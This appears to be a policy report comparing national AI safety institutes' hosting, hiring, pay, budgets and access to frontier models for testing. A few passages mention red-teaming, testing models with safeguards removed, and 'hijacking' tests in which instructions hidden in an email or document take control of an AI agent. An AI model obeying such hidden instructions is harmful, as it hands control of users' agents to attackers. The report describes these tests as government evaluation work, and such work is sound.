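The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2024 that institutes built from scratch, like Britain's, appeared to be moving faster than those that grew out of existing bodies. Its strongest evidence was the EU AI Office, which still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. Britain and the United States had each filled a comparable post within twelve weeks of appointing a head.

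Singapore was already a counterexample in the same comparison. It had adapted an existing centre and had red-teamed a frontier model by about September 2024, before the American institute had announced a test. The pattern mostly disappears when the Japanese and Australian records are added.

| Unit | Type of host | First known testing of a model | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | existing university centre | by September 2024 | about 4 months at most |
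| Australia | new branch of a ministry | by early July 2026 | 219 days at most |
| UK | new directorate of a ministry | by 5 February 2024 | 287 days at most |
| US | new unit in a standards agency | by 22 October 2024 | 356 days at most |
| Japan | new unit in a public agency | none by its own staff as of April 2026 | more than 27 months |

The units that were fastest and slowest to build technical capacity are both hosted by existing organisations. Japan's was the slowest, even though it was among the quickest to open, about two months after the prime minister's order, so an opening date is a poor guide to how quickly a unit built capacity.

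None of these times should carry much weight. Singapore's is counted from when the government gave an existing centre a new title. Counted from the centre's own start in June 2022, it was about 27 months, and the red-teaming may have begun before the new designation. Counting this way makes any government that repurposes an existing body look faster. Australia's figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the department had already planned the structure and begun work on recruitment and purchasing before ministers announced anything.

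The tests also differ. The UK and US were examining models that companies had not yet released, which requires an agreement with the developer and secure handling of the model. Charlton, the responsible Australian minister, said in *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, that Australia's institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month, but he did not say they were unreleased. A competent team could start testing models already on sale in its first week, because anyone with an account can query them.

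Other factors varied along with the host, and the largest was political backing. No one backed the EU's safety unit as Sunak had backed the British team. Money was a close second. The Japanese plan compares the institute's supplementary budget of ¥380 million with Britain's initial £100 million, which it converts to about ¥20 billion, more than fifty times as much. When the Cabinet Office explained why the institute could not run its own evaluations, it blamed a shortage of staff and funds and did not mention the institute's host, IPA.

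Local talent also matters and is harder to obtain. London had Google DeepMind and several strong university groups nearby. CSIS noted that institutes had opened offices in places like San Francisco to be closer to such talent. Starting later can partly make up for a lack of local talent, since there were no former institute staff to hire in 2023. Australia hired people who had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind, and its May 2026 agreements with Britain and Canada gave it access to their testing methods.

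With five units and at least four confounders, nobody can isolate the effect of the host. Britain's speed probably came more from money and the prime minister than from the unit being new. If being new does help in itself, the likely reason is that the leader can choose the first ten or twenty people for the job, while an established body tends to start with whoever is available. The EU's slow search for a head of AI safety fits that explanation, but ordinary Commission hiring procedures could also explain it.

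### What existing agencies offer

An existing agency can lend a new unit staff on its first day. Those staff know how to run a laboratory, hire through the agency's system and write contracts that pass an audit, even though they may know nothing about frontier models. Hogarth had to assemble much of that expertise while also looking for researchers. An agency that already does testing also has relevant experience. LNE and NIST both specialise in measurement, and much of the work of evaluating AI models is making sure that repeated measurements give the same result.

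An existing agency has a legal standing that a new directorate lacks. A public body with its own statute can usually sign agreements, hold money and employ people in its own name. Its older duties also give it a reason to exist when ministers lose interest in AI. Placing the unit in a standards agency also addresses much of the complaint about duplication that IAPS recorded.

Trust is another advantage, though it is hard to measure. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies urged Congress to authorise the American institute, presenting this as a way to further NIST's existing efforts. Companies had dealt with NIST for years and knew what to expect. They also had an interest in the outcome, since NIST writes voluntary standards and cannot impose fines, so companies may favour a host agency because it requires little of them.

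The main weakness of this case is that few agencies already carry out research, test products and issue guidance, all of which the institutes are supposed to do. CSIS remarks that this combination is unusual in one government body. Even Singapore's centre, the best fit of the group, began with a broader remit in digital trust. A government that picks an existing agency will therefore generally still have to build a new team inside it, which is most of the difficulty.

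A small unit inside an agency with working laboratories is probably the sensible choice for a country without Britain's money or supply of researchers. The unit should have a full-time technical head, its own budget, direct access to a minister, and staff who report to nobody else in the agency. Singapore came closest to this. Japan chose a similar host but began with a part-time director and borrowed staff.

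A separate directorate makes more sense where no suitable agency exists, or where the only candidate is also the industry's regulator or main promoter. It also makes sense when a prime minister is willing to spend time on it. Without that support, a new directorate is a small section of a large department, with fewer allies than other sections and the same hiring procedures.

Japan is leaving the institute in IPA but changing most other things about it. In December 2025 Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, told two ministers to aim for a staff of 200, like Britain's, and the government put ¥8.8 billion into strengthening the institute. The Cabinet Office has asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Three of the posts are for administration and five are mainly for sector guidelines and certification. The roadmap for the institute calls for 60 staff within fiscal 2026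 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the prime minister's target.

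## Hiring technical staff on government terms

To reach 60 staff by March 2027, the Japanese institute has to add 29 people in twelve months, about one every 12 or 13 days. Ministries may lend some of them, but any machine-learning researchers from outside government will have to go through a hiring process designed for career civil servants.

### From vacancy to first day

Officials first give the post a grade, because that fixes the pay. Few governments have grades meant for AI researchers, so most use grades meant for other jobs. When the US center was hiring an "AI Research Scientist" in December 2025, the official title in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* was "IT Specialist (AI)", at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. The UK institute has its own scale. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert that closed on 30 September 2026, lists five levels from £65,000 to £145,000. A government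 only has to get a new scale approved once, but that can take months, while placing a post on an existing scale should take days.

Advertising takes several weeks. NIST kept its vacancy open from 4 to 29 December and posted the notice on its own website ten days before the deadline. It told applicants that assessors would read only the first two pages of a résumé. Those pages had to include dates and hours for every job the applicant wanted counted, which left little room for a researcher's publications.

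Selection takes weeks or months, depending on the system. The UK institute puts candidates through up to six stages, including a technical assessment, a research interview and a final meeting with senior leaders. Applicants for about 40 contract posts at the EU AI Office must register in a general recruitment database, know a second EU language and pass a central multiple-choice test, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Officials search the database whenever a post opens. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for posts that begin during 2027, so recruits will wait at least almost four months, and some could wait more than a year. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, said candidates had taken other jobs while waiting to hear.

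In one advert, the UK institute requires a criminal record check and a baseline security check before anyone starts, and strongly prefers people who are eligible for a further counter-terrorist check. A stricter 2025 advert for the institute, on the jobs site Jobijoba, required full Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, which is more thorough. Candidates need at least two years' residence in the UK for Security Clearance, so a researcher newly arrived from abroad would not have qualified. Neither advert gives waiting times, but baseline checks generally take days or weeks, and the highest levels of vetting take months.

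By 2026 the institute was hiring for at least some posts after only baseline checks and considering applicants of any nationality. This lets people start work sooner, but staff without higher clearance can't see the secret information that some weapons tests require.

The US center and the EU AI Office hire only their own citizens. That rule limits hiring especially in Europe, where the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, as the policy researcher Siddhi Pal told Transformer. By contrast, the UK institute's red team has an American co-leader, Xander Davies, who studied at Harvard and then chose London over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

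Recruits from AI companies can also have conflicts of interest, because they often own shares in those companies. Shares in a private company can be slow to sell and expensive to give up. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the government. The company's value was about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon reach $900 billion, The New York Times reported in May 2026.

Finally, the recruit has to serve a notice period and perhaps move to another country. This takes most senior people one to three months, and the government can only compensate by making the offer earlier.

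### The pay gap

| Employer | Year | Advertised pay | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | about $87,000–$195,000 |
| US center | 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 | $120,579–$195,200 |
| EU AI Office | 2025 | – | $55,000–$120,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute (AI security) | 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 | about $61,000–$69,000 |

Technical workers at the top AI companies could easily get packages worth $1 million or more in 2025, and a few got hundreds of millions, according to Transformer. A $1 million package is five times the highest salary that the British or American unit advertised. The real gap is slightly smaller than these figures suggest, because company packages usually include shares that may fall in value, EU staff pay little tax, and the UK institute adds a pension contribution of about £21,600 at its top level.

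The British and American pay ceilings are almost identical in dollars, so pay alone can't explain why the UK institute has several times as many staff. Citizenship rules probably explain some of the difference, and the number of posts each government will fund explains more. In May 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. The US center's funding of roughly $15 million for the year would pay for about 43 such employees if it bought nothing else.

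London pays less than San Francisco for most technical jobs, so a salary of £145,000 is more competitive there. It is nearly three times the top of the range that The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, offered in June 2026 for work on AI security. The UK's AI Security Institute can compete quite comfortably with universities on pay, but it can hardly compete with companies.

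Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". The institute offers them access to unreleased models and direct contact with the prime minister's office. People who accept such a large pay cut tend to care deeply about the work. They may also share a view of how dangerous AI is, which a chief scientist should bear in mind when interpreting ambiguous test results.

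### Ways around the rules

The UK mainly relies on a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. At the highest level in 2026, the base salary was £74,605 and the allowance £70,395. The 2025 advert on Jobijoba listed the same total of £145,000 but a base of £68,770. The base rose by 8% and the allowance shrank to match, so the institute's best-paid researchers gained only a larger pension contribution. An allowance can bring government pay close to market pay, but if the total is capped, the gap widens again as market pay rises.

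Hogarth told Transformer that the institute could act like "great startups within government" because its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its posts are also exempt from the standard civil service pay framework for digital jobs, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

The United States has a stronger exemption on paper. Under the law in FindLaw's *Hiring critical technical experts*, the Secretary of Commerce can appoint scientists and engineers to NIST outside the normal rules on appointment, grading and pay, and pay them up to the vice president's salary. But NIST can have no more than 15 of these experts, shared between the center and the rest of the agency. The power expires on 9 August 2027, though a 2026 Senate bill would extend it to 2035, according to Congress.wiki. Roll Call (2026) reported that a House bill would set a separate cap on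 the center's experts.

NIST also gained a "direct-hire" power in 2019 for some computing, engineering and science posts. ExecutiveGov reported that managers could skip several legal steps, including preference for groups such as veterans. This shortens selection but does not raise pay. Separate federal schemes for senior scientists allow salaries above $195,200, and the Institute for Progress considers them necessary for team leaders. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

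Fixed terms suit people who want to serve for a while and leave. They suit the EU less well, since its new contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a maximum of six years. Recruits would have to leave a secure job and move to Brussels for a post that the Commission may still cancel for lack of budget.

Borrowing staff is quicker than hiring them. In May 2024 Britain and Canada agreed to create routes for secondments between their institutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The US center takes guest researchers and works with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. American agencies can also lend each other staff or take people temporarily under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, though the Institute for Progress calls such measures piecemeal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge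 Capacity* recommends amending that act, or writing a new one, to bring in more people from private companies.

The UK institute announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, and the US center has one downtown. These offices save local recruits from having to move, but they only help with applicants who are willing to accept the salary, which buys relatively little in San Francisco.

### How many they hired

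The UK institute is the only one of the three bodies with a reasonable series of technical headcounts.

| Date | Body | Technical staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | UK institute | 23 | – |
| May 2024 | UK institute | more than 30 | – |
| 2024 | US center | most of the total | about 20–30 |
| mid-2025 | EU AI Office | – | more than 100 |
| August 2025 | UK institute | about 90 | about 250 |
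| autumn 2025 | EU AI Office | – | more than 125 |
| June 2026 | EU AI Office | most of the 40-plus in its safety unit | more than 140 |
| October 2026 | UK institute | more than 100 | – |

Britain added about four technical staff a month between May 2024 and August 2025. Growth then seems to have slowed to around one a month, although the later count of "more than 100" is a minimum and the true number could be much higher. No count was published for the end of 2024 to compare with Hogarth's target of 50 to 60 researchers, but steady growth would have put the institute at or slightly above that target.

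The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the UK institute had "roughly 100 employees", probably counting only technical staff. The institute had reported 250 staff nine months earlier. With 90 technical specialists, it had nearly two other employees for each technical one. The Institute for Progress assumed in its plan for the US center that one support worker could serve six to ten technical staff, and cited the UK institute as a comparable case. It counted policy staff separately, which explains some of the difference, but a government that used its ratio could have too few people to handle contracts and vetting.

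There is no dated count of the US center's technical staff after 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reported that the UK institute had more than three times the center's staff. The center could have up to 80 people if that compares total staff, or up to about 35 if it compares the whole center with the UK institute's technical staff. The lower figure fits better with the Associated Press's description of the center as "tiny" in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST had once hoped for much more, asking in its March 2024 budget request for $47.7 million and 44 new positions for AI research, testing and standards (NIST, 2024).

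The European Commission's AI Office grew more slowly than planned. The Commission said in May 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year later it had a little over 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and it passed 140 only by June 2026. These totals include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* took the June 2026 figure for the safety unit from an answer to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so it had at least 21 technical people and perhaps twice that.

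The EU had the most trouble filling senior posts. The safety unit had no head for 18 months, until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse's background is in digital policy. The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty a year after applications closed in December 2024. A shortage of applicants can't fully explain this, because the office received dozens of applications (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*).

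### Who left and who stayed

Little is known about turnover among ordinary technical staff, because none of these units regularly reports it. The known moves suggest that governments lose some people to one another. At least two members of the EU AI Office joined the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer, while Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the UK institute to the EU AI Office. Australia has also hired former staff of the UK institute. These moves hurt the unit that loses the person but keep the experience in public service.

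Several prominent researchers have stayed longer than the phrase "tour of duty" implies. Leung joined the UK institute in October 2023 and became its vice-chair three years later. Irving arrived in early 2024 and was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist in June 2026. In Washington, Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, more than two years after his appointment. In Britain, Krueger and Chowdhury had left early on, after only months.

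The US center came close to losing most of its staff at once. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that every probationary employee at NIST expected imminent dismissal and that the cuts would gut the center. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of NIST's 3,400 staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* explained that federal workers are usually on probation for their first year or two, and sometimes again after a promotion. The center had appointed its first director only a year earlier, so almost anyone it had hired from outside was still on probation.

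NIST dismissed 73 people on 3 March. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidise semiconductor manufacturing, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. The center's researchers were spared, but any new unit with similar employment rules will be vulnerable, because a government that cuts its newest employees first will do the most damage to its newest organisations, whatever it thinks of their work.

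Later losses were smaller. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the center, which would be a tenth of its staff if it still had about 30. The Associated Press mentioned departures in November 2026 without saying how many.

### Hiring from the companies under test

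Critics of these units worry that their staff are too close to the developers, and the hiring record gives this worry some support. The UK institute's leaders include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. Selling shares removes the direct financial interest, but staff may still have friends at these companies. A tester on a two-year "tour" may also hope to work for one of them afterwards, and so have a reason to be lenient.

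The usual reply, that hardly anyone else has the skills, is convincing for the few posts that require experience of building frontier models but weaker for the rest of a testing team. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that experts in testing and evaluation were especially difficult to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. However, Davies came from a university, the UK institute's interim director came from GCHQ, and Jan Brauner, the first employee of the EU's safety unit, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

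There is little sign so far that former company staff are lenient towards their old employers. The New York Times reports that the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the institute keeps much of its research private and outsiders would find it hard to detect a lenient judgement.

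Ties to a company can also do harm without biasing the testing. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the US center. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

Governments should probably keep hiring from AI companies, but require recruits to sell their shares and keep them off tests of their former employer's systems for about a year. A large unit can manage this by moving people between teams, but in a unit of 30, the only person who understands a developer's systems may be the one barred from testing them. Banning staff from returning to the industry would deal with the remaining conflict of interest, but it would put off many of the best candidates, who already have to accept a fifth of their market pay.

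### A vacancy in January

Suppose a unit that already has test suites and access to models opens a vacancy on 5 January. The timetable below takes the advertising period from NIST and the testing time from the UK institute. The other durations are fairly optimistic assumptions.

| Step | Length | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 25 days | 30 January |
| Selection | 6 weeks | 13 March |
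| Offer, pay approval and baseline vetting | 4 weeks | 10 April |
| Notice period and sale of shares | 8 weeks | 5 June |
| Induction and learning the test suite | 4 weeks | 3 July |
| Automated tests, quality checks and write-up | 2 weeks | 17 July |

The first usable result arrives after 193 days, and the recruit has been at work for only the last 42. Making an offer a month earlier would save a month, compared with one week from doubling the speed of the tests.

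Most complications push the date back. If the recruit has to design a new evaluation first, the result could easily slip to October. If the work involves secret information and higher clearance takes six months from mid-March, testing can't start until mid-September. And if the preferred candidate takes another job in April, the unit may have to advertise again and would then be unlikely to have a result by the end of the year.

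A researcher on secondment can skip the advertisement, the selection stages and most of the notice period. With the same allowance for vetting, induction and testing, the result would arrive in mid-March, four months sooner. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a national reserve of experts who have already passed vetting, which would save more time. The US center has a standing form for people who want to work there, but NIST warns that it does not count as an application, so anyone who fills it in still has to wait for a vacancy and apply.

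## Paying for staff and computing power

A unit can't advertise a vacancy until someone has set aside money for the salary. The UK institute's budget plan runs to March 2030, but in early December 2026 the US center still did not know how much money it would get for the fiscal year that had begun on 1 October.

### The sums, year by year

British financial years run from April to March. American ones run from October to September and are named after the year they end in. None of the sums below is a record of money spent.

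| Unit and date | Sum | Kind of figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, April 2023 | £100m | promise | none stated |
| UK, 2024/25 | about £50m | outside estimate | one year |
| UK, 2025/26 | £66m | planned allocation | one year |
| UK, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m (£60m a year) | planned allocation | four years |
| UK, October 2026 | £120m extra | promise | none stated |
| US, fiscal 2024 | $10m | ceiling | one year |
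| US, July 2024 | $10m | one-time grant | none stated |
| US, fiscal 2025 | $47.7m extra | request, for all of NIST's AI work | one year |
| US, fiscal 2025 | $10m | ceiling | one year |
| US, fiscal 2026 | $10m | ceiling | one year |

The estimate for 2024–25 comes from CSIS. The allocations from 2025 onwards come from DSIT (2025), the science ministry's research budget plan, in which officials said the numbers were a guide and might not match final spending. Underspending is common. Britain's National Audit Office (2025) found that the ministry as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, about 5% of its budget. A new unit is especially likely to underspend because it can't hire fast enough.

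The £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI action plan. The money gave the institute security but left it no room to grow, because its yearly budget fell by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and would then stay flat while prices rose. The ministry said the money was meant to "maintain current operations", although the ministry's research budget was growing faster than inflation.

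In October 2026 ministers decided to expand the institute after all, promising it an additional £120 million over an unspecified period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year if spread over the three full financial years left in the settlement. Spending it all in one year would triple the budget but leave the institute with staff it could not afford afterwards. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms in the Chancellor's plans, of which the institute's share was about a sixth.

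The American sum has hardly changed. The Biden administration asked for more, but the $47.7 million in its fiscal 2025 budget request, summarized in NIST's *FY 2025*, also covered standards, guidance and research elsewhere in the agency, so it overstates what the institute would have received. Congress instead kept NIST at its fiscal 2024 level for another year, which Public Knowledge (2025) and other advocacy groups complained about in a letter to the House.

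The institute got a second $10 million in July 2024 from a federal fund for modernising agencies' technology, MeriTalk reported. NIST's director said in the announcement by the GSA (2024), the agency that houses the fund, that the money would speed up the development of testing. The one-time award doubled the institute's funding. Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman, told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

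### Authorization and appropriation

In US law, an authorization permits spending up to a certain sum, while a separate yearly appropriation, written by different committees, provides the money. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year for the center, according to Roll Call, but the center would get no extra money until Congress appropriated it. So far the center has received money every year without an authorization of its own.

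The center also depends on how NIST divides its money. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, and the statement explaining the agreement set out how to use it. According to Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter, the statement allots "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million for the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST's director could give the center $6 million and still follow the instruction.

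The director can apparently also add to the center's funding. The Institute for Progress put that funding at roughly $15 million in May 2026, so NIST was probably adding money from its other AI work. The extra money helps in a good year, but NIST may want it back when the agency is under pressure.

NIST, the center's host, has faced budget pressure for most of the center's existence. Its total budget fell by 10% in fiscal 2024, the year the institute got its first money. Most of that cut fell on buildings, while the research and development budget fell by about 4%, from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration proposed a much larger cut, asking Congress for $831.9 million for the whole agency, a reduction of about $628 million according to NIST (2025). Congress instead raised the budget by $392 million, but negotiators did not publish their agreement until January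 2026, three months into the fiscal year. Until then, the center's managers had to plan for a NIST budget that might fall by 43% or, as happened, rise by 27%.

This was happening again in late 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its fiscal 2027 bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. A stopgap law was keeping agencies open until 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled. Stopgaps generally continue the previous year's funding and forbid new programmes, so a unit that wants to expand has to wait even when most of Congress supports the expansion.

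Parliament also votes on spending every year. DSIT, the British science ministry, sent a parliamentary committee a memorandum listing the totals that needed approval, including one for running costs such as staff. But a government with a majority can expect to win the vote, so managers can rely on the Treasury's plan and offer someone a three-year contract. June 2025 is therefore the safest date for Britain's multi-year budget, a little over two years after the taskforce was announced. The US center does not yet have a multi-year budget.

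A British funding settlement is only a plan, and ministers can change it without a new law. The science ministry reserved the right to move research money between years and away from programmes that perform poorly. In July 2026 the government said it would move the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. A unit's money normally moves with it, but different officials may have to defend the settlement next time.

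### What a test costs

Salaries are predictable, but the cost of running tests can vary a thousandfold. AI companies charge for use of their models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. The cost of an automated test is roughly

number of tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token.

Suppose the price is $10 per million tokens. A bank of 500 questions, each asked once and using 2,000 tokens, costs $10. An agent uses far more tokens because it reads files, runs programs and tries again when something fails. A set of 100 agent tasks, with ten attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt, costs $100,000. If the testers allow 100 million tokens per attempt, it costs $1 million, a tenth of the US center's $10 million. These prices and token counts are illustrative, and discounts for repeated text can lower the bill considerably.

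Testers could save money by stopping the agent early, but a well-funded attacker would not stop at the same limit. An agent may fail with a small computing budget and succeed with a larger one, so a cheap test can make a model look safer than it is. The UK institute warned of this in cyber tests in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute wanted readers to interpret every result alongside its computing budget, and added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

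Expert red-teaming and uplift studies require less spending on tokens and more on people. An uplift study needs volunteers, supervisors and often a laboratory, and the cost of these does not fall when models get cheaper.

### Supercomputers, purchases and free credits

Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, over twenty times its yearly budget. It doesn't own these machines, which also serve other researchers. They include Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said the government is spending up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030, enough to build a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and expand the network that includes Isambard-AI twentyfold.

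Testers can use a supercomputer to study models that anyone can download, or to try out a method by training small models. It does not help them run a closed model such as Claude, because the developer keeps the model on computers it controls. A government has to buy access to a closed model or, before its release, get access from the developer.

Companies may also give credits, which are prepaid allowances of model use. The largest known example is at Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute. HM Treasury gave the lab £100 million and announced up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits will probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because companies usually value credits at list price and pay less than that to run the model.

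Free credits let a new unit start work before its purchasing department has signed a contract, and they save public money. But they can't be used for salaries or a competitor's model, and staff who build their tools around two companies' products may find it hard to switch when the credits run out. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for the biosecurity lab, because its job is to detect biological threats with AI, which doesn't require it to evaluate its donors.

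The problem is worse for a testing unit, because a company that limits the credits also limits how long an agent can work. The UK institute's finding implies that this alone could make the company's model look less capable, even if the company hid nothing. A government could accept free access for the first round of tests and keep enough money to repeat the most important ones at full length after release. At $1 million per repeat, Britain could afford several a year, while the US center could hardly pay for one.

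### Budget per person

The comparison below uses the exchange rate from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave Britain's £120 million funding increase as $161 million. The comparison excludes that increase because nobody has said when the institute will get it.

| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £60m (about $80m) | $10m |
| Technical staff | about 100 | 20–30 |
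| Budget per technical employee | about $800,000 | about $330,000–$500,000 |
| Share of £50bn in company spending | 0.12% | 0.015% |

The American staff range dates from 2024 and includes a few non-technical people, so the true figure per technical employee could be somewhat higher. The British figure is a little too high if the institute has many more than 100 technical staff.

The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000. At that rate, 30 people would cost $10.5 million, more than the center's entire $10 million budget, leaving nothing for computing without help from NIST. In London, 100 people would cost $35 million at the same rate, leaving about $45 million for computing, grants, contracts and the other staff.

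The last row of the table uses a rough figure from Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, who told the House of Lords in July 2026 that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year. A company responsible for a tenth of this would spend £50 billion a year, which is equivalent to the UK institute's yearly budget every ten and a half hours and the US center's every 80 minutes. A smaller developer spending £5 billion a year would still spend the UK institute's yearly budget in about four and a half days.

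A government doesn't need to match these sums, since most of the money goes on data centres and testing a model costs far less than building one. The difference in spending matters more for hiring and for how much testing a government can do. A company can run an agent for a hundred times longer than a public tester can, at little expense relative to its budget.

### Does eight times the money buy eight times the capacity?

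In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the US center's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That ratio matches the British plan of £60 million a year. If the extra £120 million arrives over three years, the ratio will be closer to one-thirteenth.

The staff numbers differ by less. The UK institute has perhaps three to five times as many technical people. Early output differed even less. In 2024 Britain had about three times as much money as the US, counting the one-time grant in the American total, yet each unit published its first test results about 13 months after it was announced. The American unit had help that did not appear in its budget, including NIST's managers and British test suites.

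Later output is harder to compare. DSIT (2026) reported that the UK institute had tested more than 30 models, but the US center has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. A smaller appropriation was not the reason, since the center's funding ceiling was the same $10 million as when it was publishing.

Too little money can still stop a unit from working at all, and Japanese officials partly blamed low funding for their institute's lack of testing. But Australia's institute, with about A$7.5 million a year, was testing models within weeks of opening. This suggests that a few million dollars is enough for basic tests if a unit has its own engineers and experienced partners. Beyond that, more money mainly buys longer agent tests and tests of several models at once. An extra $10 million would probably help the American institute more than the British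 one, because salaries already take up most of the American budget.

Japan may soon provide better evidence of how much funding matters, because its government has put about 23 times the institute's earlier supplementary budget into strengthening it while keeping the same host agency. If the institute is running its own evaluations by the end of 2027, lack of money was probably a large part of the problem, although the government is also changing how it hires, which could explain some of the improvement.

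## Getting access to models and producing tests

Completed tests are the only proof that a testing unit can do what its budget and staffing suggest. To test an unreleased model, the unit needs the developer's cooperation. The UK institute and the US center have both relied on voluntary arrangements for access, so companies have had a large say in what governments see and for how long.

### How a pre-deployment test runs

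The unit and the developer first agree on what the testers may see. On 5 May 2026 the US center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after a model's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none under these agreements.

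Tests of a model's skills are easier to interpret when its safeguards are removed. A model can fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to try, and it scores zero either way. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, then add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese model with three American ones, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. To measure the American models' skills, CAISI used versions without the filters but with the trained refusals still in place. To measure their safeguards, it used the versions that ordinary customers get.

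Anyone can download an open model, so testing one requires no agreement with its developer. The center ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

Testers finish as many stages as the available days allow. They usually prioritize cyber and biology. The center's GLM-5.2 report also covered mathematics, science, software engineering and "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent.

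The developer normally gets the findings first, so that it can fix problems before launch. Publication is optional and comes last. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it came four weeks after release. Developers also decide which outside findings to include in their own safety reports. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US center. The UK institute may have found more, or the companies may have left out problems that the US center reported.

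### From promises to agreements

The promises companies made in 2023, first to Sunak and then at Bletchley Park, left most of the terms open. Pre-release testing was unusual at first. When Anthropic revealed that it had shared a model with the UK institute before launch, MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called it "a rare move".

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic put their promises to the US center in writing. By the following autumn, both companies were doing more than sharing finished models. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, they reported on 6 October 2025 that they had worked with both governments' units to strengthen the companies' safeguards. The UK institute had described the companies' contribution as deep access to their systems.

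The center later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The center took 20 months to go from agreements with two companies to agreements with five. Later in May 2026 the Department of Commerce removed the details of the three newest agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

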